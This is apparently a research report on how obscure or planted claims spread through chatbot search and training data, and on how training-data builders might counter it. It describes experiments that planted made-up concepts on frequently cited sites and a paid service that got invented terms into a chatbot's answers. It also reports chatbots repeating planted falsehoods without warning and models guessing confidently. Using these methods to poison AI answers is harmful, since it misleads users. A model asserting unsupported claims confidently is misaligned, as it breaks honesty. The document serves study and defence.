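Adding statistics, citations and a summary to a page made no detectable difference, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. Coined terms did about as well as the average claim. When the researchers added two phrases from the page to a neutral question, the page appeared in 38 to 39 percent of answers, up from 29 to 32 percent. People who hear about a method from its inventor tend to use his terms when they ask about it, so they may be more likely to get his page.

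A preprint server is an established site, so a preprint on Ferrant averaging would probably reach more users than a post on a new blog. The study did not test preprint servers, though. It also used only one page per claim, so it doesn't show whether thirteen pages would appear more often than one. The researchers chose the free versions of these chatbots, and all three are older than the leading models of late 2026.

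### Posts on sites that chatbots already cite

Liu and colleagues tested whether people could reach AI search by posting on sites it already used. They studied ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity, Grok and six Chinese platforms, first collecting 17,211 citations from answers to a fixed set of questions. Each platform's 20 most-cited sites received between 21 and 71 percent of its citations. On average, about 13 of those 20 sites let ordinary users publish.

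The researchers then wrote articles about a made-up concept, a made-up product, and an opinion on a widely discussed subject, and posted them on sites that the platforms often cited. Eight of the ten platforms cited the articles about the made-up concept within seven days, while three cited those about the product and three cited those about the opinion.

Liu and colleagues also calculated how often the platforms cited the articles from the day each one first did so.

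| Topic | Platforms that cited it | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Made-up product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Opinion on an existing subject | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

Competition from existing text may explain why the opinion did worst. It can't explain the product's result in the same way, because nobody had written about that product before either. But the researchers asked which product to buy, and models could answer with established products instead. Similarly, Ferrant averaging would face more competition if a user asked how to reduce training costs than if they asked about the method by name.

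The researchers invented ten more topics and published three posts on each to check that the result did not depend on their choice of made-up concept. Over a week, 32.4 percent of 2,100 answers cited one of the posts, and 28.8 percent repeated a planted detail. One of the ten topics never appeared. The two teams chose different sites and questions, so the similarity to the 31 percent in the data-void study means little.

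The choice of site mattered in this study too. In five matched pairs of a frequently cited site and a rarely cited one, the post on the frequently cited site appeared first every time. The best of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts before one appeared. On a site the researchers hosted themselves, 40 posts produced no citations within a week. An inventor who posts only on his own new blog may reach nobody through AI search, however much he writes. A preprint could do better, because even the Chinese platforms, which rarely cited the major English-language sites, did cite technical ones such as arXiv.

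Topics with more posts on a frequently cited site received more citations, but with diminishing returns. A topic with one post received 24 citations across the ten platforms, and a topic with 20 posts received 128, an average of about 5.5 more for each additional post. The researchers used a different invented topic for each number of posts, so the topics themselves may explain some of the difference.

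The researchers also paid for publicity from one of the companies that now sell "generative engine optimization", which means trying to get a client's material into AI answers. They made up an imaging technique, posed as scientists who wanted more attention for a recent publication, and paid 14 dollars. Within 28 minutes the company had published 13 posts on five sites. An hour later, the Chinese chatbot Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated the made-up terms, which it had not used before the purchase.

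This was a single purchase for one topic, with a confirmed citation from one chatbot, so it shows that such a service can work but not how often. The case is close to that of Ferrant averaging because the supposed clients wanted attention for a technical method that nobody else had written about. The main difference is that their method did not exist.

Liu and colleagues counted citations and the details that answers repeated, but didn't measure whether the answers endorsed the claims or warned about them. A cautious answer that attributed the claim to one unverified post would count the same as one that stated it as fact.

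### Why well-known falsehoods are easier

Chatbots do better with false claims that others have already refuted. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. They asked six chatbots with web access two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true.

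On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled, all six corrected the question. The chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Google disagreed with the scoring and said the questions didn't represent normal use.

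Another recent audit, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), found a similar failure rate. Ten Western chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 24 percent of the time. Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53 percent of the time, mainly because they often declined to answer.

An earlier NewsGuard audit found worse results. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, chatbots spread false claims in response to 18 percent of questions in August 2024 and 35 percent in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of questions they refused to answer fell from 31 percent to zero. Among the questions they answered, the 2024 rate was about 26 percent, so roughly half of the rise came from answering more questions. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) also attributes the rise partly to web access, which made chatbots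 more accurate on some questions but exposed them to more misinformation. The audits used different claims, so the better results in 2026 don't prove that chatbots have improved.

When chatbots in the data-void study used the page, they presented its made-up content without a warning 73 percent of the time. This happened in only 109 of the 504 answers, or 22 percent, because the chatbots mostly avoided errors by not using the page at all. That overall rate is no worse than NPR's, whose chatbots failed about a quarter of the time, but NPR also had a stricter standard. It did not count an answer from Meta AI as a successful debunking, because the answer repeated a false story and only mentioned a lack of official confirmation in the sixth paragraph.

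A chatbot can find a published rebuttal by searching. A search about the monastery, for example, can return reports that Russia shelled it. The chatbot then has to recognize that its sources disagree and choose between them. In *The SMeL Test*, reasoning models did this well when one source was clearly better. Nobody has published a rebuttal of Ferrant averaging, so to answer cautiously, a chatbot would have to recognize that there are no independent tests, which is harder than recognizing a contradiction.

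*AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, compares how well models fact-check claims with and without selected evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best combination scored 0.90 with the evidence and 0.27 without it. The researchers concluded that models were limited mainly by access to the right information, not by their reasoning about it.

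NPR also describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools gave more inaccurate answers when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. He and other researchers found that fact-checking articles in a model's training data may also help a great deal. A rebuttal can therefore improve answers that come from training as well as those that come from search.

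Good sources don't guarantee a good answer, however. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it published articles about those claims. Medicine has plenty of reliable text, yet BMJ Group (2026) reports that half of answers to evidence-based questions were “somewhat” or “highly” problematic.

Chatbots also differ in how they treat a questionable source. One of the false stories in NPR's test concerned how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president. ChatGPT replied that the reported figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. When asked the same question in a separate audit, Microsoft's Copilot cited an article from a network of fake news sites, according to NewsGuard. ChatGPT's answer is a good example of how to handle obscure technical claims,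 because a chatbot can tell users where a claim comes from even if nobody has refuted it.

### From search answers back into training

Search could also help a claim get into a later model's weights. Suppose a chatbot finds the preprint and tells a user that Ferrant averaging halves the compute. The user puts the answer in a blog post, Common Crawl stores the post, and a developer includes it in a training set. The next model then trains on another page about the method, worded differently enough that MinHash would probably not flag it as a duplicate. If users publish that model's answers too, the process becomes a feedback loop.

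The evidence for this loop covers its steps separately. The data-void study and the experiments by Liu and colleagues show that chatbots can pick up a claim from a few pages and repeat it. People also publish AI-written text on a large scale, on sites such as Grokipedia and alphaXiv.

The steps after publication are less certain for any particular page. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a Mozilla study of Common Crawl, quotes the archive's main crawl engineer as calling its share of the web "very, very small". A user's blog post may never enter the archive, and if it does, quality filters will probably remove it. Even if a few posts survive, they might be too little text for a model to learn the claim.

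Claims could reach training data more directly through conversations, since developers may train on what people type into a chatbot and on its replies. In the data-void study, the researchers opted out of having their ChatGPT conversations used for training to avoid influencing later models.

To demonstrate the full loop, researchers would have to publish a made-up detail and follow it into chatbots' answers, then into pages that people wrote from those answers, and then into a later model with search switched off. The false text would have to stay online for months or years, where it could mislead people. The data-void researchers took their pages down when the experiment ended, and Liu and colleagues deleted the articles from their main experiment too.

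Live search can create a faster loop without new training. Chatbots can cite a page within days, so if a user posts a chatbot's answer about Ferrant averaging, another chatbot could use that post as a source in the same week. Citing the post alongside the preprint would be circular sourcing. The user might also copy any warning in the original answer that only the inventor had reported the saving, but in the data-void study, most answers that used a planted page included no warning.

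## What can the builders of training data do?

The builders of a training set can't test every method its pages describe. But they have information that the finished model usually lacks, such as each page's address, the date of the crawl, and which other pages have similar text. They could use it to give the thirteen pages about Ferrant averaging less weight, or to show the model the source of those pages. Most of these measures could also harm sound work whose pages look similar.

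### Counting one source once

Ordinary deduplication looks for similar text. Builders could instead group pages by the source they derive from, so that the inventor's preprint, blog post, draft, mirrors and rewordings together get the weight of one document.

No known training set groups web pages this way, but some developers already keep some of the records needed to do it. Nijkamp and colleagues store each page's address, crawl time, language and hash, and treat the number of domains carrying a text as a sign of quality. They could instead use the same records to count one inventor's text on six domains only once.

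Developers can also separate finding copies from deciding how many to keep. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* describes one such method, which gave the best overall results of those compared on FineWeb-Edu and improved every test score on a second collection that included code. Controlling the number of copies therefore doesn't have to harm a model's general ability, though these tests didn't measure its belief in a particular claim.

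The closest working example of grouping by origin comes from mathematics. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) describes a model that writes computer-checkable proofs. Its developers found many reworded copies among their easier practice problems. When two problems matched, they chose curated problems over machine-made paraphrases and older sources over newer reformulations. The same rule would keep the preprint on Ferrant averaging and drop an AI-written summary of it.

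These developers knew which collection each problem came from. Web pages often don't state where their text came from, so a program would have to infer it from links, dates and shared phrases. Dates can mislead, because a crawler may reach a mirror before the original.

The main risk is merging independent reports. An engineer who tests Ferrant averaging will probably describe the method in the inventor's terms and cite his preprint. A program that treats these as signs of copying could group the engineer's test with the inventor's own claims and discard it.

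Developers can make such mistakes reversible by marking copies instead of deleting them. *Institutional Books* (2026) describes a collection of scanned books containing 1.39 billion paragraphs. Its builders label near-duplicate paragraphs and generally leave them in place, so anyone who later trains on the books can decide what to do with the near-duplicates.

### Matching copies by meaning

MinHash misses most reworded copies because it compares sequences of words. Some developers add a stricter check. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection's engineers count how many words they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one page into another. This helps them avoid deleting pages that only look alike to MinHash but doesn't help them find rewordings.

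Matching by meaning compares the lists of numbers that an embedding model produces for two texts. A program measures their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, and treats pairs that reach a chosen threshold as duplicates. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a paper on checking claims, used this method after MinHash to remove any claim with a similarity of at least 0.70 to one already kept.

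Specialist collections can contain a lot of this repetition. For *ManufactuBERT* (2025), a language model for manufacturing, the developers combined MinHash with matching by meaning and removed about 80 percent of their documents. The model still did well on general language tests, but those tests wouldn't show whether it had lost rare facts.

*CuraWeb* found that matching pages by meaning makes many mistakes on the wider web. Pages in a technical field share so much vocabulary that different pages can look like copies. Even for pairs with a similarity of 0.99 or more, a simple threshold had a false-positive rate of 37.5 percent.

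They replaced the threshold with a points system. A match at 0.99 or above adds 8 points to a page's total, a match between 0.98 and 0.99 adds 7, and the program removes the page only if the total passes 10. Two such matches are therefore enough to remove a page, but one alone is not. This reduced the false-positive rate in the top band to 28 percent, which is still high for a step that deletes pages.

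For an obscure claim, the most damaging mistake a deduplication program could make would be to delete a rebuttal. An embedding model might place "Ferrant averaging halves the compute" and "Ferrant averaging does not halve the compute" close together, because they have the same subject and nearly the same words. The program could then remove the engineer's test as a copy of the inventor's page. No known study has measured how often this happens.

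### Carrying retractions and deletions forward

Developers could also remove text that its publisher has withdrawn. Before building each new training set, they would compare their stored web addresses and DOIs with current lists of retracted papers and deleted pages, then remove the matches and any copies in the same group. The stored hashes would find only exact copies, so finding altered copies also depends on good grouping.

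No known study describes or tests a training set that carries retractions forward in this way. Ordinary deduplication is a poor substitute, even when developers keep the latest version of each page, as they did for Olmo 3. A withdrawal notice shares almost no wording with the paper it replaces, so MinHash would treat the two as different documents and keep both.

A simple alternative is to keep only the latest capture of each address. For the bixonimania preprint, that would be the withdrawal notice. But the rule would also discard good pages whose addresses now show only an error message or an advertisement.

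Deletions from Wikipedia articles are easier to handle because a new download of the encyclopedia won't include the deleted sentences, although mirror sites may still have them.

None of this would do much about Ferrant averaging, since nobody is likely to withdraw its preprint. Removing declined Wikipedia drafts, as a developer might remove retracted papers, would have excluded the draft on Donna Strickland, who later won a Nobel Prize.

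### Labelling pages with their source

Developers can keep a doubtful page and put a label in front of it that identifies its source. The model might then learn which sources are useful, as the model in the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues learned to distinguish reliable from unreliable tags.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) describes an early test with made-up facts. In one setting, mixing junk into the training data cut the amount of useful knowledge a model could store by a factor of 20. When the researchers put a special token before every useful text, the reduction was only a factor of 2, although they never told the model what the token meant.

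Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tried labels on real web pages in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90 percent of training, every page began with its domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org. They trained the model to predict only the page's own text, not the domain name. For the last 10 percent, they left the names out so that the model would also work without them.

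A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7 on ten tests. Ordinary training on the same amount of text gave 55.7 and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. Using the domain names therefore reduced the data needed by a third, although the researchers ran each experiment only once.

Replacing each domain name with a random string also gave an average of 56.7. The model apparently benefits from seeing which pages come from the same place, even if the name is meaningless. This is discouraging for obscure claims, because a model can learn very little about the reliability of an inventor's blog from two posts. Mirrors could make the problem worse, because ten copies on ten sites would have ten different labels, which might make them look more like separate sources.

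Later experiments found smaller or less consistent benefits. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. They tested each model on nine tasks, giving it either no worked examples or five before each question.

| Label during training | Average with no examples | Average with five examples |
|---|---|---|
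| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Topic and format | 46.3 | 46.7 |
| Address and quality score | 45.8 | 46.1 |
| Method of Gao and colleagues | 46.2 | 46.7 |

Web addresses clearly helped only when the prompt included examples, and Gao and colleagues' method gave no gain. The researchers suggest that differences in data, models and testing software could explain this.

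*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) suggests why prompt length matters. In experiments with artificial languages, models trained with labels were worse than those trained without them at working out from a short prompt what kind of text they were reading. They caught up when the prompt was longer, but a user's question about Ferrant averaging may be only one line long.

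In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found that quality scores helped if they were precise enough. Scores in steps of a tenth raised the average to 47.3, compared with 46.6 for whole-number scores. Adding the precise score to the address gave no lasting further gain. The scores came from the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which favors an encyclopedic style, so the inventor's Wikipedia draft might get a flattering score.

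*KoCo* (Li, Cai and Shen, 2026) labelled pages by type of source, such as academic, government or personal, as well as by the kind of content and how long it stays valid. A small language model chose the labels from each page's address and text. The researchers then continued training the model from Gao and colleagues on labelled pages and tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

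The model's score barely changed, from 36.3 to 36.6, when the questions had no label, but it rose to 40.4 when the researchers put a label for a reliable type of source before each question. A developer could add such a label to every question automatically. For Ferrant averaging, however, an "academic" label might make the model more likely to repeat the inventor's preprint, which is also an academic source.

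None of these experiments measured whether labels reduce belief in a claim that has only one source. TruthfulQA, for example, covers widespread misconceptions that other pages correct. There is also some evidence against relying on labels. Slocum and colleagues put explicit warnings on their false documents, but the warnings did little to weaken most of the resulting beliefs, at least in finetuning.

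### Scoring accuracy as well as style

Some developers include accuracy in their quality scores. For *Gaperon*, a team at the French research institute Inria had Llama 3.1 70B label 500,000 web pages as low, medium or high quality. The team asked the model to judge each page on accuracy (defined as "factual reliability and use of credible sources"), clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness. They then trained a small classifier to predict these labels.

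This is better than ignoring accuracy, but it is a weak test of an obscure claim. Each page gets one label for all six criteria, so good writing can make up for a doubtful result. The classifier also reads only the first 512 tokens. In a preprint on Ferrant averaging, those tokens might cover the abstract and introduction but not the section showing that the inventor tested only one small model.

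The Gaperon team also checked whether quality classifiers favour benchmark questions, which developers use to compare models. Copies of these questions leak onto the web, and a model that trains on them can get a misleadingly high score. The team hid 35 benchmark questions, with their answers, among 99,965 web pages and had four classifiers rank them all.

The classifier behind the DCLM web collection put every question from two of the three benchmarks in the top 5 percent. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also ranked many of the questions highly. Gaperon's classifier, whose criteria include accuracy, did not noticeably favour them. The Gaperon team thinks the difference comes from the classifiers' training examples, since DCLM's include many short questions with direct answers and FineWeb-Edu's give high scores to school material.

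If a developer keeps only the top 5 percent of pages, a leaked benchmark question in that group becomes about 20 times as common in the training data. Gaperon's early models wrote better text than comparable models, according to an AI judge, but scored lower than most of them on benchmarks. The team lists its filtering among several possible reasons for the lower scores. A company that advertises its benchmark scores may therefore prefer a classifier that gives less weight to accuracy.

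*TRACE* (2025) describes a more specialised model that rates the reliability of web text from 0.1 to 1. The criteria in its instructions include verifiability, transparent evidence and the number of alternative viewpoints. The researchers tested it on sources that it had not seen in training, so it could not rely on memorising which sites were good. They built it to assess web pages, but developers could try using it to filter training data. It would still judge Ferrant averaging from the inventor's page alone, where the only alternative viewpoints are the ones he chose to include.

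### Is it better not to filter at all?

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, question whether developers should filter web text at all. They made five filtered versions of a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl. Three versions each used one rule: keep only English, remove repetitive pages, or require at least two common English words. The fourth combined these with similar rules and kept 13 percent of the text. The fifth used DCLM's full process and kept 2.1 percent.

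The researchers trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text many times, and tested how well they predicted text from three other collections, two of web pages and one of AI-written teaching material. For models with at least 330 million parameters, training on the unfiltered sample eventually gave better predictions than training on any of the five filtered versions. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, seemed unlikely ever to do better without filtering than with any of the first four filters. Results on three common benchmarks were noisier but broadly similar.

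The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so its poor result might have been due to a lack of text. The researchers repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens filtered the same way. The unfiltered sample still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

With enough training, a model with 330 million parameters did better when researchers added web pages with shuffled words to its training data, except when they added eight times as much shuffled text as real text. They suggest that a large model can keep bad data from interfering with good data, and that even a shuffled page shows which words tend to appear together.

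Filtering still makes sense for today's developers, because larger collections need much more training before unfiltered data works better. A model with a billion parameters reached that point after about one pass through a collection of 670 million tokens, but needed about ten passes through one of 10 billion. Extrapolating to 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, the researchers estimate that training without a filter becomes the best choice at around 10³⁰ calculations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far.

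The study doesn't show that promotional text is harmless, because one obscure claim has almost no effect on how well a model predicts text in general. The researchers also say that false text that looks identical to high-quality text may be an exception. They expect that a model would learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if enough pages said so, but they did not train a model to test this.

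To check how common contradictory text is, researchers searched Common Crawl for pages with keywords from exam questions in four subjects and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer.

| Subject | Average number of supporting pages | Average number of refuting pages |
|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
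| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

This is reassuring for textbook facts, which many people have written about and checked. But the same search for Ferrant averaging would find thirteen pages that support the inventor and none that refute him. That result would look much like the one for world religions, even though all thirteen pages come from one source.

Another of their tests suggests why well-written false text could be a special case. Models trained with the shuffled pages lost their advantage when predicting the first token of a document, where a model can't yet tell whether the page is shuffled. The disorder is obvious a few words later, but a polished preprint with an exaggerated headline result may contain no such clue.

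### When a filter makes the right answer more common

In an appendix, Mohri and colleagues give a simple theory of when filtering helps. They treat a large model's answer as a vote among similar training examples. If P is the share of the vote for the right answer, and R is the rate at which wrong examples pass the filter divided by the rate at which right ones pass, the right answer's share after filtering is:

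P / (P + (1 − P) × R)

The share rises only if R is below 1, meaning the filter removes wrong examples more often than right ones. Suppose Ferrant averaging doesn't work and an engineer has published a test showing this. If all fourteen pages have equal weight, the engineer's page has one fourteenth of the total weight.

| Treatment of the pages | R | Engineer's share |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, or one that treats both sides equally | 1 | 7% |
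| Inventor's pages pass half as often | 0.5 | 13% |
| Inventor's pages pass twice as often | 2 | 4% |
| Inventor's thirteen pages count as one | 1/13 | 50% |

A filter that favours the inventor's encyclopedic style would make the model's information worse. Grouping pages by origin would help far more than a filter that halved the inventor's chances, as long as the grouping kept the engineer's page separate from the inventor's.

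Without the engineer's test, P is zero. Developers could filter out some or all of the promotional text, but that wouldn't raise P, because filtering can't add evidence that nobody has published.

### What filtering costs unknown authors

The most serious objection to filtering by standing is that it would remove new and correct work by unknown authors. Muon, the optimizer that Kimi K2's developers later adopted, must also have had only its inventors' claims to support it at first. A filter that required independent support would have removed the first descriptions of Muon, along with those of methods that failed.

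It would also favour subjects and languages that already have more coverage. A new way to train chatbots may get independent tests within months, while a speech recognition tool for a language with few speakers may never get any. The speech tool could work just as well, but fewer people are able to test it or have a reason to.

No known study has measured how much sound work by unknown authors is lost to filters. The closest evidence is about technical pages in general. The *CuraWeb* team found that a standard rule against pages with too few letters was removing useful pages full of mathematical formulas. After the team dropped or loosened eight rules and let pages on mathematics, science and code skip this filtering stage, the number of documents that passed rose from 12.7 billion to 34.2 billion.

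Gaperon's classifier illustrates the trade-off. The team published its errors on 10,000 test pages, measured against Llama's quality labels, which can also be wrong. Removing only the pages the classifier rates low eliminates 63 percent of the low-quality pages and 1.3 percent of the high-quality ones. Keeping only the pages it rates high, as the team did for its English text, eliminates 95 percent of the low-quality pages and 23 percent of the high-quality ones.

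Suppose there are 1,000 pages about little-known training methods that nobody has tested independently. Of these, 100 promote inflated claims and 900 are sound. Suppose also that the classifier treats the promotional pages like low-quality ones and the sound pages like high-quality ones.

| Rule | Promotional pages removed | Sound pages removed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove pages rated low | 63 | 12 |
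| Keep only pages rated high | 95 | 203 |
| Require an independent test | 100 | 900 |

Moving from the first rule to the second removes 32 more promotional pages and 191 more sound ones, or about six sound pages for each promotional one. If half of the 1,000 pages were promotional, the same change would remove only about two sound pages for every three promotional ones. A strict filter is therefore easier to justify where inflated claims are common, but developers rarely know how common they are.

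The example also makes a favorable assumption about the classifier, which may rate well-written promotional pages as high quality. If it rated all 100 that way, the second rule would remove only about 23 of them and still remove 203 sound pages.

Counting each source once would harm unknown authors much less. The student's modest preprint about a trick that worked once would keep its full weight, because it has no copies. The inventor's thirteen pages would together have the same weight as that preprint.

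## Can a model learn to be properly unsure about obscure claims?

Even if developers counted the inventor of Ferrant averaging as a single source, their training data would still contain only his account of the method. They can't add tests that nobody has run, but they might be able to train a model to recognise that the tests are missing and tell users so.

### How researchers measure confidence

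A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent chance of rain. Researchers can measure a model's confidence by asking it for a percentage, reading the probability it gives to its answer, or asking the same question many times and counting how often the answer stays the same.

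Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gives its confidence in each answer.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 10 points |
| 60% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 0 points |
| 30% | 20 | 8 (40%) | 10 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group. In this example it is (50 × 10 + 30 × 0 + 20 × 10) / 100, or 7 points. A model can score perfectly on this measure without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Of the 100 answers here, 66 were right, so a model that assigned 66 percent confidence to every answer would have no calibration error.

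The Brier score accounts for this. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The model in the table scores 0.207, while the one that always gives 66 percent scores 0.224.

### Matching the text instead of the world

Pretraining tends to produce good calibration. If a model assigns 90 percent probability to continuations that occur only 80 percent of the time in the training text, lowering that probability reduces its average penalty, so training lowers it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints OpenAI's measurements for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

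The training penalty measures how closely the model's probabilities match the text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose the training text describes 100 obscure methods, each known only from its inventor's claim that it halves the compute, and only five really do. A model that gives "halves" a probability near 100 percent after each name matches the text almost perfectly. If it answers users with the same confidence, it will be right 5 percent of the time. Further training on the same text wouldn't fix this, because it would only bring the model's probabilities closer to the text.

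Researchers couldn't measure this error directly either. To know that five of the methods work, someone would have to test all 100.

### Facts that appear only once

The best-known theory of why models state falsehoods addresses a different problem, missing facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that a calibrated model must sometimes make up facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues extended the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model with only pretraining should get at least about 20 percent of birthday questions wrong.

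The argument rests on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much is missing from a sample. If many people's birthdays appear only once in the training data, many other people's probably don't appear at all. A model can't work out those missing birthdays, and if it was trained to imitate text, it will usually produce a plausible date.

The proof assumes that the training data contains no errors. It compares writing a correct statement with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid, and it labels everything in the training text as valid. "Ferrant averaging halves the compute" therefore counts as valid because the inventor published it. Kalai and colleagues mention that models repeat errors from their training data, but they do not analyze this formally.

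Counting appearances could be misleading here. The inventor's claim appears on thirteen pages, so it wouldn't count as a fact that appears once, while the claim in the student's modest preprint, about a trick that worked one time, would. The counts differ only because other sites copied the inventor's text more often.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues also explain why later training doesn't remove these errors. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

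"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75 percent, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60 percent sure can expect 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 points, from answering, so it should say "I don't know".

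| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Kalai and colleagues want developers to use this rule in the main benchmarks, because a few separate honesty tests would have little influence if leaderboards still rewarded guessing.

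The rule discourages a model from answering when its confidence is low. Suppose a model trained on the inventor's account has 95 percent confidence that Ferrant averaging works. At the 75 percent threshold, its expected score for answering is 0.95 − 0.05 × 3, or 0.80 points, so it answers. If only 5 percent of such claims are true, its actual average is 0.05 − 0.95 × 3, or −2.80. Repeated penalties could lower its confidence, but only if the people writing the answer key knew which claims were true. If they took the answer from the preprint, the model would earn a point for repeating the inventor's claim.

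### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, publishes a benchmark that penalises guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models answer without search and are told that abstaining is better than being wrong. The company defines a model's "hallucination rate" as its wrong answers divided by all the questions it answered wrongly, answered only partly or declined.

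The table shows results from October and November 2026 on an updated version with 3,000 questions. The Gemini models ran at high reasoning effort, and the other models ran at their maximum effort.

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

The first four figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the last two from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's models show that a leading model can mostly avoid guessing. A high rate doesn't mean that most answers are wrong, though. Claude Opus 5.5's rate and overall score imply that it got about 65 of every 100 questions right and 17 wrong, while Argon got 48 right and 2 wrong. A user who wants as many right answers as possible might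 still prefer Claude.

The incentives that Kalai and colleagues criticised have changed a little. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, avoiding wrong answers on this test now counts for 5 percent of the company's main index of model ability, and accuracy on it counts for 10 percent.

The benchmark still doesn't measure whether models treat obscure claims as better established than they are. Jackson and colleagues took their questions from authoritative publications and made sure each had one short, exact answer, such as a date or a number. They removed questions that were ambiguous or depended on a particular source. A question like "Does Ferrant averaging halve the compute?" wouldn't qualify because it has no settled answer.

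Also, a low rate shows restraint only when a model doesn't know the right answer to a settled question. A model that had learned the inventor's claim would be recalling an answer, so it might repeat the claim even if it almost never guesses. The authoritative publications also include documentation written by a product's makers. That documentation is a good source for what a programming command does, but someone else needs to check the makers' claims about performance.

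### Does a belief fit with related facts?

A model's confident answer can be easier to overturn than it seems. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that one Qwen3 model answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, its accuracy on them fell to 33.8 percent. In one example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but changed its answer when several other chatbots appeared to agree on someone else.

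Xu and colleagues suspected that a belief is sturdier when the model also knows related facts, such as the rest of Viana's career. They collected 2,000 facts about science, culture, society and sport, with an average of about eight related questions for each. Their score multiplies how often the model gets the main question right by the geometric mean of how often it gets each related question right:

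score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

If a model always gets the main question right and gets three related ones right 100, 80 and 50 percent of the time, its score is the cube root of 0.4, or about 0.74.

The researchers then took the facts that each model had got right every time and compared the highest-scoring 35 percent with the lowest-scoring 35 percent. The table shows how far accuracy fell, in percent, when other chatbots or outside sources pointed towards a wrong answer.

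| Model | Chatbots: low-scoring facts | Chatbots: high-scoring facts | Sources: low-scoring facts | Sources: high-scoring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.7 | 16.0 | 20.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.8 | 17.6 | 24.3 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 22.6 | 11.3 | 22.1 | 12.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 28.3 | 18.7 | 19.3 | 11.8 |

The score therefore provides information that repeated questioning does not. Asking the models to reconsider their answers made them more resistant in nearly every test, but step-by-step reasoning sometimes made them less resistant. Having one chatbot give the right answer when all the others were wrong also helped noticeably.

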